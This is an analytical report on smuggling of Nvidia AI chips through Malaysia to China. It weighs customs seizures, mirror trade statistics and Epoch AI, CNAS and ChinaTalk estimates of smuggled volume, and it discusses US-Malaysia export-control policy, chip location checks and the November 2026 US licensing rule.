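The anonymous accounts contain details that no customs form would include, such as the broker's advice to set up a shell company or the engineers' reasons for dividing up the drives. But a broker may exaggerate to attract business, and readers cannot judge how much an unnamed source saw personally. Such accounts are most useful as leads for investigators.

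The 2026 seizures make the earlier finding less reassuring. Customs found 102 servers under descriptions that a search of export records for AI servers would have missed, so officials who relied on such a search in 2025 could easily have overlooked similar cargo. The seizures do not disprove the finding, because it concerned a Chinese company using servers inside Malaysia, while the seized machines were in an airport warehouse a year later and, according to customs, were leaving the country.

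The lack of earlier announced seizures is not very informative, because customs officers had little reason to stop correctly declared AI servers before the permit rule. The rule also gave traders a new reason to disguise their cargo. Smuggling may have grown since the rule, or an existing trade may have become visible because the rule made it illegal.

*Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes a review that could test part of this directly. The GB300 chips in Bloomberg's report arrived four months after the permit rule took effect, so under MITI's reading of the law, sending them abroad would have required the ministry's permission. Officials can check whether anyone applied for it and, if nobody did, ask Speedmatrix to show them all 17,544 chips.

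## What trade statistics and estimates show about the scale

A count of Speedmatrix's chips would cover only one company. Trade statistics cover every declared shipment, including those that no reporter or police officer has investigated. But they are much less specific, because they record the type of product and its value, not the chip model or end user.

### Comparing two countries' records

When a Malaysian company sells a server to a Chinese one, the sale should enter the statistics twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports of the same goods:

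Gap = China's recorded imports from Malaysia − Malaysia's recorded exports to China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written by Isabel Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is US$3.2 billion, or 84 percent of what China recorded.

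A gap like this can reveal smuggling only if smugglers declare goods falsely at one border and accurately at the other. AI chips fit that condition unusually well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. A Chinese importer therefore had much less reason than a Malaysian exporter to misdescribe a server. A shipment that smugglers hid from both customs services would not add to the gap.

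Customs services classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Heading 8471 covers computers of all kinds, and 8473 covers their parts. Nvidia puts its AI servers under 8471.50 and separate accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Neither code shows how many H100s, if any, a server contains.

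An exporter who declares an AI server as "computer components" may move it from the first heading to the second. Malaysia would still have a record of the shipment, but its figure for servers would be too low. The false descriptions that customs reported at the airport would produce a gap of this kind if smugglers used them on ordinary exports. So would an honest disagreement between two customs services over the right code. If Malaysia recorded billions of dollars more in exports of computer parts than China recorded in imports, that would suggest the missing servers had been recorded as parts.

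The number of chips that the US$3.2 billion gap could represent depends on their price. At US$400,000 for an eight-chip server, close to the average in the October seizure, it would buy 8,000 servers with 64,000 chips. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the US$2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, and at that price per chip the gap would represent about 102,000 chips. But Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared what they actually paid, the gap might represent as few as 32,000 chips. All three figures assume that the entire gap consists of servers with restricted chips.

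### Innocent explanations for the gap

An innocent explanation has to account for both the Chinese import and the missing Malaysian record, and some of the obvious explanations cannot account for both.

China's imports surely included some servers without restricted chips. Ordinary web and storage servers share a trade code with AI servers, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H20 to China until April 2025. Epoch AI puts Chinese purchases of that chip at almost US$18 billion, so if a modest share of H20 servers were assembled in Malaysia, their value would be enough to fill the gap. But exporters would have had no reason to hide lawful servers, and Malaysia should have recorded them. H20 sales can explain why China imported so much, but they don't by themselves explain why the two countries' figures differ.

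Differences in valuation do not explain much of the gap either. Countries usually value imports with freight and insurance included and exports without them. This makes a noticeable difference for most goods, but air freight within Asia costs well under 1 percent of an AI server's price. A reseller's markup could matter more, but even if China recorded every server at twice the Malaysian value, the US$0.6 billion of exports would account for only US$1.2 billion of imports, leaving US$2.6 billion unexplained.

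Trade through Hong Kong is a much more likely explanation for the gap. China's published figures normally assign imports to the country where the goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a factory in Penang sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The server adds to the gap even though both records are correct.

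This trade was already large before the chip controls. Malaysia exported US$6.2 billion of computers in 2022, of which US$985 million went to Hong Kong, according to the trade-data site OEC. Only the United States bought more, and mainland China was not among the top five markets. Exports to Hong Kong had grown by US$571 million in a year, and Washington introduced its first AI chip controls only in October 2022. Two more years of exports at the 2022 rate would total nearly US$2 billion, or about 60 percent of the gap. Some of those computers were not servers and some presumably stayed in Hong Kong, so the contribution at that rate would be smaller, though the trade may also have grown since 2022.

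Adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong to the smaller figure in the comparison would show how much this matters. It would not show that the servers were legal, because Hong Kong is also a common stop for smuggled chips. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from Hong Kong warehouses. At least one said it had obtained its chips in Malaysia. Such advertisements don't prove that any chips were sold, but they are a reason not to assume that everything sent to Hong Kong ends up in mainland China.

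Goods in free zones also complicate the comparison. Countries normally exclude cargo that is only passing through from their trade statistics, but it can be hard to decide whether cargo stored in a zone still counts as passing through. If Malaysia excluded servers that traders bought and sold in a zone, its export figure would be too low even with honest reporting.

But the same rules can hide smuggling. If a Taiwanese server passed through Kuala Lumpur airport on its way to Shenzhen, Malaysia would treat it as transit cargo and leave it out of its exports. China would normally record it as an import from Taiwan, so it would appear on neither side of the comparison unless the Chinese importer gave Malaysia as its origin. Both seized shipments were on this kind of journey, so the gap may be a poor measure of the trade that customs says it interrupted.

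The trade data are evidence that the record is incomplete, and smuggling is a plausible cause. Juniewicz's phrase "consistent with" is about as strong as the evidence allows. Without separate figures for Hong Kong and for free zones, it is hard to tell whether smuggling accounts for most of the US$3.2 billion or a small part of it.

### What a smaller gap after July 2025 would mean

Malaysia's permit rule took effect about three-quarters of the way through the two years that Juniewicz studied. If the gap narrowed afterwards, it would be tempting to credit the rule. But several other changes would also narrow it, and they would leave different traces in the data:

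| Change | Malaysia's recorded exports to China | China's recorded imports from Malaysia | Neighbouring countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule deters smugglers | Little change | Fall | Gaps stay about the same |
| Smugglers use other countries | Little change | Fall | Gaps grow |
| Malaysian exporters use the right code | Rise | Little change | Gaps stay about the same |
| Chinese importers start hiding chips | Little change | Fall | Gaps shrink too |

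The third row is quite likely to account for some of any improvement. An exporter with a permit has to declare the servers as controlled goods, so shipments previously declared as parts, through carelessness or otherwise, would start to appear as servers. That would close the gap even if the same machines went to the same buyers.

The rule's effect is harder to isolate because Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in the same month, which Epoch AI says appeared to reduce Chinese demand for black-market chips. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself. Either government's decision could have caused a fall in smuggling through Malaysia in late 2025. Once Beijing began to discourage Nvidia purchases, some importers may also have become less willing to declare them accurately.

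At least some diversion seems to have continued. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte said it had checked the serial numbers of AI servers with banned Nvidia chips that reportedly turned up in Shanghai. The numbers matched those of servers it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Serial numbers are far better evidence than a difference between two national totals because they link particular machines to a particular sale.

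If the servers are in Shanghai, the permit rule did not stop that customer or whoever bought from it. But one case cannot show whether such shipments became rarer. The machines may also have gone through a third country, in which case an analyst looking only at Malaysia-China trade might miss them.

### The servers coming in from Taiwan

Taiwan's export figures cover the other half of the journey. In March 2025 Taiwan exported US$1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up 366 percent from US$402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2023 the figure was US$3.4 million. Because exports grew from such a low base, the dollar amounts are more informative than the percentages.

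Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan rose further in April 2025, to US$2.74 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The total for the first four months was US$6.45 billion, compared with US$4.88 billion in all of 2024. Imports had fallen from US$1.12 billion in January to about US$627 million in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. A few large orders can account for swings of that size.

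These articles call the goods GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, but the public Taiwanese figures use broader headings that group cheap laptops with AI servers. The sources also disagree about March, for which TrendForce gives US$2.40 billion. Subtracting the other three months from the four-month total leaves about US$1.96 billion, which is closer to the lower figure.

It is unclear whether the surge lasted. The Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026) reported that imports of all goods from Taiwan were RM1.1 billion higher in December 2025 than a year before. At their April level, computer imports alone would have exceeded the 2024 monthly average by more than RM9 billion. Either they had fallen a long way by December, or imports were already unusually high in December 2024, or Malaysia was buying much less of something else from Taiwan. AI servers could also have been arriving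 from other countries by then.

Even if every dollar went on AI servers, the spring figures would not show diversion. A country's imports of servers can go to four places:

Servers imported = installed + waiting in storage + lawfully re-exported + diverted

Taiwan's figures measure only the left side. To learn anything about the last term, an investigator needs to know the other three.

Malaysian data centres could have absorbed many of the imported servers. At US$400,000 each, US$6.45 billion would buy about 16,000 servers. With cooling included, they would need some 210 megawatts, or 15 percent of the 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Teoh reported in November 2026. Adding imports from all of 2024 brings the share to about 26 percent. Much of that capacity serves ordinary computing or opened after April 2025, so there may not have been room for every server, but the import figures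 are not absurdly large for the industry they were supposed to supply. Approved data-centre investment reached RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with RM1.25 billion in 2021.

Buyers also had a reason to stockpile in the spring of 2025, before the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. It would have made sense for either a company with a half-built data centre in Johor or a smuggler to take delivery in April and leave the servers in their boxes.

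Some of the imports were probably materials for Malaysian factories. Malaysia is a major hub for building AI servers, as TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) noted when the permit rule came out. A factory's supplies could look like finished computers in the data, because Nvidia uses the same product code for its finished DGX servers and its HGX products, which include the eight-chip boards that server builders buy. Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia were only US$61 million in March 2025, about 3 percent of its exports of complete systems, but this figure may leave out factory supplies recorded under that code.

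Tom's Hardware dates the first jump in exports to December 2023, shortly after Washington tightened its chip controls. The timing is fairly good evidence that the controls moved business to Malaysia. But Chinese companies that could no longer install chips at home could either rent servers in Malaysia lawfully or smuggle them out, and both would have increased exports from Taiwan at the same time.

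Individual shipping records avoid some of these problems. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million in total, slightly more than the single consignment seized in October. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low. It counted only records that named the chips, so it would have missed both airport shipments.

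### How Epoch AI estimated total smuggling

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate starts from court documents and news reports rather than trade data. It covers chips smuggled into China through any country, but not servers abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

Epoch AI's estimate is in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and an older A100 as about a third, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI calculates the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

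The first calculation estimates diversion. It begins with public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of 2025. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up nearly 90 percent of the H100-equivalent total. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the 136,000 chips that Bloomberg found in import records and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites.

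Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. It counts between half and all of the US$2.5 billion of Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It reduces the total further by assuming that reporting is about 80 percent accurate. Finally, it raises the total to include undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25 percent of smuggling has been discovered, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote gives the top of that range as 60 percent.

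A rough version of the sum shows how much depends on the detection rate. Taking the midpoint for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and 80 percent of that is 153,000. The total then depends on how much smuggling has been detected:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 191,000 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 10 percent | 1.53 million |

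The full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI based its central value for that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Chip smuggling resembles fraud in some ways, since both leave invoices. But nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and the evidence does not show whether 15 or 50 percent would be a better guess.

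The second calculation, based on resale, multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that year and spoke to 11. Some sold a few dozen chips a month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

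Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that a typical vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that such vendors handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 144,000 for the year. For April to July 2025, when the US government had blocked the H20, Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers. The Financial Times had reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost US$400 million of chips in that period. The vendor-based side of the estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

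Epoch AI combines the two estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range and calculates the total. The spread of these totals gives the range of the estimate. The combined estimate, which gives more weight to the diversion side, is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

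The bottom of the combined range is higher than the bottom of either calculation's range because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, and when one draw is very low, the other usually is not. That is reasonable if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but they may be related. Several cases appear in both, and some of the servers in the Financial Times report may have come from the Supermicro scheme. If the newspapers and prosecutors have exaggerated the trade, both calculations are likely to be too high.

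Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the real total is above 300,000. Its combined range roughly supports this, but the diversion evidence alone implies a nearly one-in-five chance that the total is lower. Sun's guilty plea has made the largest input more credible than it was in April.

Epoch AI does not estimate how much came through Malaysia, and its inputs are consistent with a wide range of shares. If Supermicro's Company-1 was elsewhere and none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, cases with a known Malaysian connection make up about a tenth of the remaining allegations. If Company-1 was in Malaysia and all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the share is over 90 percent.

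### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed public estimate of how many chips were smuggled to China, putting the 2024 total at 140,000. ChinaTalk gives their 90 percent range as about 17,500 to 780,000. A CNAS analysis from late 2023 had found relatively little smuggling but predicted that larger schemes would follow.

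| | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Total through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from the same work, and all three relied on many of the same news reports.

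The later totals differ mainly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The totals are much closer in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates about 466,000, while ChinaTalk's 2025 figure and CNAS's figure add up to 378,000.

One new case can change these estimates substantially. After the Supermicro indictment, the median in ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The additional chips were already in China or on their way there before the public knew about them. An estimate that properly accounted for undiscovered cases would change less when one was discovered, unless that case was much larger than expected, as this one was.

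### The airport seizures beside these figures

The June and October seizures were worth about US$25 million together, and the 102 servers probably held between 528 and 816 chips.

| Comparison | Share |
|---|---|
| Value seized, against the US$3.2 billion trade gap for 2024 and 2025 | 0.8 percent |
| Value seized per month from January to October 2026, against the average monthly gap | 1.9 percent |
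| 816 chips, against Epoch AI's 466,000 smuggled through 2025 | 0.18 percent |
| 528 chips, against the same estimate | 0.11 percent |

It is easy to read these percentages as the share of smuggled chips that Malaysia catches. An interception rate, however, has a specific meaning:

Interception rate = goods seized ÷ (goods seized + goods that got through)

Both figures in a comparison must cover the same route and period, and none of these comparisons meets that condition. Customs made both seizures in 2026, while the trade gap and Epoch AI's estimate end in 2025. The gap may include a lot of lawful trade and probably leaves out much of the transit cargo that officers were inspecting at the airport. Epoch AI's estimate covers every route into China, including many that Malaysian customs had no chance to inspect. Customs also has not confirmed that either shipment was going to China.

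The amount smuggled through Malaysia in 2026 is unknown, so the seizures don't show what share customs caught. Customs caught half if smugglers tried to move US$50 million of servers through the country that year, but only 1.6 percent if they tried to move US$1.6 billion, the average annual gap. A successful deterrent would also reduce seizures, because fewer people would try to smuggle servers.

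Epoch AI's detection rate cannot fill the gap either, because its central estimate of 25 percent counts smuggling that is eventually discovered, often long after the chips have arrived. Detection is much easier than interception, since an investigator who catches a regular smuggler can find years of earlier shipments in the invoices. The Supermicro case reportedly exposed US$2.5 billion of purchases, but it did not bring back the servers that had already reached China.

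Customs could measure part of the problem directly by opening a random sample of consignments declared as computer or electronic components. If officers opened 300 and found no AI servers, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such consignments contained any. But if 20,000 of these consignments crossed the airport in a year, up to 200 could still contain AI servers. If each were worth as much as the October shipment, together they would be worth about US$2.4 billion.

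## The dispute over whether Malaysia's controls are enough

Nobody has measured how many AI servers leave Malaysia under false descriptions, and the governments involved disagree about who should. American officials have pressed Malaysia since early 2025 to monitor AI chips more closely. Malaysian ministers reply that they enforce Malaysian law, and that the United States has information they need to do so properly.

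### How American pressure led to the permit rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put Malaysia in a middle group of countries, each with a limit equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although large data-centre operators could apply for separate allowances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the limit. A shipment the size of October's, with 30 servers of eight chips each, contains 240 chips, so a Malaysian company could have bought one without using any of the national allowance.

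The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Baker Botts describes the replacement as a more targeted policy that scrutinised Malaysia and Thailand more closely because chip shipments and data-centre investment there had risen quickly. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the administration had drafted limits on AI chip sales to those two countries. President Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on Malaysian goods that month, which gave Malaysia a second reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. MITI issued its directive on 14 July.

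The timing of the directive and the then trade minister's March 2025 account of what Washington was asking for both suggest that American pressure was the main reason for it. Fortune, carrying an Associated Press report, says that Malaysia acted under pressure from the United States. But no published document shows that American officials asked for this particular rule, and Malaysia had its own reasons to want one after months of bad publicity.

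MITI may have hoped to prevent American licensing, and the United States imposed none for sixteen months. The draft limits of 2025 did not take effect, but the rule of 19 November 2026 imposed a licence requirement on both countries and three others.

The two governments also covered export controls in a trade agreement, which Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its section on economic security commits Malaysia to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement came three months after the directive, so it cannot have been the reason for the directive. It had not taken effect by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate, and its legal status since then is unclear. Anwar's recent statements do not sound as if he has already promised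 to follow every American restriction.

### Malaysia's position

When MITI announced the permit rule, it said it would "not tolerate the misuse of Malaysia's jurisdiction for illicit trading activities", Bloomberg Law reported. Ministers can now cite two seizures as evidence that they meant it. The Next Web similarly interpreted the June seizure as showing that the controls "have teeth".

On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how the Americans could expect Malaysia to enforce their rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of the buyers, which it would use to track shipments in a public registry. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports that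 the authorities lack proper records of chip customers.

Johari has a good point about who holds the information. Nvidia and the server builders know whom they sold to, and US officials can demand those records, as they did in the Megaspeed investigation. Singapore has complained of getting little US help with its own inquiries. American rules have also been hard to follow from abroad. BIS took a year after the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal to confirm that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia still needed a licence, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains.

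But Malaysia could collect much of this information itself. Every import declaration names an importer, and MITI could require companies to register advanced chips when they bring them in. The American rules don't prevent that. The list of Malaysian buyers would also have been of little use in October, because the servers were in the free commercial zone on their way to another country and may not have had a Malaysian buyer.

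Anwar's concern is lawful trade and investment. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States. He also said he would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. He had said in November, as Teoh reported, "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments."

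In practice, Malaysia has already begun to apply American decisions. After the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them. But as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the American notice cites only a "significant risk" of diversion and does not say that diversion took place.

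### The American case for going further

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on chip exports on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The witness, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. In 2025 the company had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

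The hearing focused much more on Megaspeed than on Kuala Lumpur airport. Senators of both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to the company and Huang's undisclosed relationship with its former chief executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither Fortune's report on the October seizure nor The Next Web's report on the June seizure quotes an American official.

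Those who want tighter controls argue that a permit system screens only people who apply for permits. If a smuggler declares the cargo as "electronic components", only an inspection can reveal what it is. Inspections are rare and can fail. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly prepared thousands of replicas for inspectors to count.

Simple arithmetic supports them on spot checks. If officers opened a random 2 percent of the consignments declared as components, a network that sent five shipments of servers would have about a 90 percent chance of losing none. Opening 10 percent would lower that chance to 59 percent, but it would take five times as much work and delay much more lawful freight.

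The same arithmetic also suggests that Malaysian customs officers had a tip or had learned what to look for. If they had opened 2 percent of consignments at random and stopped five from one network, that network would probably have sent about 250, which is less plausible.

American officials have disagreed about how far chip controls should go. In August 2026 the White House opposed the three main chip bills in Congress, according to Semafor. Three months later the Commerce Department issued its own rule. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that called the rule the latest sign of how the Huang affair was influencing the administration.

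### The cost to industry

The suspicion is already hurting Malaysian data-centre companies financially. Bankers told Teoh in November that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for new data centres and expected delays of up to six months. One said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, lost RM5.5 billion in market value in a week, more than a hundred times the value of the October shipment, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

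These losses are evidence that uncertainty is expensive, but it is harder to say how much of the cost comes from export controls. Investors in YTL were worried about one customer. The bankers spoke before BIS had published its rule, and deals might be easier to finance under a clear rule than under a rumoured one. The bankers also had stalled deals of their own, so they were not neutral.

Chip makers have a broader objection. Opponents of tighter controls argue that the controls alienate America's partners and push them towards rivals, and that the United States should instead sell its full range of AI technology abroad, according to a summary on Mondaq. Malaysia briefly seemed to illustrate the point in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a project using Huawei's AI chips. The ministry withdrew the remarks within a day or so. Chinese suppliers were evidently an option, but the government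 was unwilling to annoy Washington by using them.

Not all technology companies share Nvidia's view. In 2025 Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys these chips in huge quantities, so it stood to gain from shorter waits. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent US$5 million lobbying against his bill and was now claiming to support it, Faisal reports.

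### China's objections

Beijing denounced the congressional bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow. Its case is strongest where American law applies to people who have little to do with the United States. Under rules in force since 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs an American licence to buy a chip made in Taiwan. A Malaysian operator now also needs one to get advanced chips for a large Chinese customer. Malaysia had no vote on either rule, and China is one of its largest trading partners.

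In November 2025 China's commerce ministry also told Malaysian officials that it had serious concerns about parts of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States. Malaysia therefore risks Chinese retaliation if it enforces its controls too strictly, as well as American restrictions if it doesn't do enough.

China's own conduct weakens the objection in principle. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, though it soon suspended them. By November 2026 Beijing was itself blocking most imports of the H200, a chip Washington was willing to license.

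### What Malaysia could change

MITI could put advanced AI chips on the strategic items list. Prosecutors would then no longer have to argue about weapons of mass destruction. The people who sent the October servers disguised them, so a listing probably would not have deterred them, but it would have made the case against them much easier to prove. A listing would add very little work for honest traders, since MITI already expects them to apply for permits.

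Customs found the October cargo by opening it, so inspections can catch shipments of this kind. Extra officers could open more consignments, but random checks alone would be an expensive way to find a few dozen crates. The officers would be most useful if they also had technical help to identify chips quickly and could see the forwarder's previous declarations.

A register of imported chips would let officials check the chips they find in a data centre against a record. They could have used it to answer some of the questions about Speedmatrix's 17,544 chips. It would not have covered the October servers unless MITI had extended it to goods in free zones.

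### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal. Many AI chips never enter the United States, because Taiwanese factories ship them directly to Asian buyers. But a June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

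One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A computer at a known place, say a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine cannot answer in its place.
3. The computer measures the time until the signed reply arrives.

The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

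Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from the next building. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply.

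The servers in the October shipment were in a warehouse, presumably switched off, so a location check could not have alerted customs to them. If they had come from a data centre that was already reporting its chips, the sudden loss of signal from some 240 of them might have raised an alarm. If they were new, the first useful signal would have come only after the buyer plugged them in and connected them to the internet. Location checks would therefore be more useful for tracing diverted chips, and perhaps for deterring buyers, than for helping officers at an airport.

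The bill does not require this method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which also lets the Commerce Department accept physical measures, such as "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, and says inspections should come at random or at very short notice. The alleged Supermicro replicas make this a serious objection. That version also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the main requirement, so a law passed in December 2026 might change nothing until late 2027.

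Nvidia acted sooner, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Faisal says the requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) also describes the tracking as mandatory for certain foreign clients. The software could help find chips missing from a large operator like Megaspeed. It would have affected the October shipment only if the servers had belonged to a customer covered by the requirement, and customs has not named the owner.

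### The November 2026 rule

The American rule of 19 November 2026 has two parts that matter for Malaysia, and they deal with different problems.

Before the licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia took effect, a smuggler could usually avoid a licence by telling the supplier that the buyer was an independent Malaysian company. A sale to such a company now requires a licence application, which gives BIS a chance to investigate the buyer before the servers leave the factory.

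This could have stopped the October shipment if the servers had been bought under such a story, but nobody has said what the seller believed. If the papers named a buyer in another Asian country and mentioned Malaysia only as a stop on the way, the rules for the buyer's country would normally have applied. Smugglers can also avoid the requirement by naming an end user in a country it doesn't cover or by setting up a company that appears to have an American parent. If the servers were going to China, the sale already needed a licence, and whoever arranged it ignored that requirement too.

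The remote-access requirement applies to data centres with large Chinese customers and addresses cases like that of the engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives. If each of the 300 servers they reportedly used held eight H100s, the combined TPP would have been about 38 million, more than three times the rule's threshold of 12 million.

Thirty such servers would total only 3.8 million. Even with Nvidia's B200 chips, more than twice as powerful, they would stay below the threshold. A data centre in Johor could therefore have installed the whole October shipment for a Chinese tenant without exceeding the threshold, provided it supplied no other Chinese customers and met the other licence requirements.

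The remote-access requirement would not have stopped the October shipment, and it could make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. If it loses that option, it may settle for Chinese chips, rent in smaller amounts or buy on the black market. It is hard to predict how many companies will choose the black market, but American officials should expect some to.

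Enforcement will also depend on what suppliers know about the users, and Malaysian data centres do not have to disclose who those users are. The day before the rule took effect, Johari was still asking Washington to explain how it applied to services for third parties, according to Malaysiakini. An operator that rents chips to a company that rents them out again may not know who finally uses them. BIS justified the country licences by the risk of diversion, but the Wall Street Journal described them, too, as a step to keep Chinese customers from using data centres remotely. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) likewise presents the rule mainly as closer scrutiny of third-party data centres.

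### The bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to the think tank American Compass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that in July Senate negotiators put both bills, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, into a package of changes to the annual defence bill. The full House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

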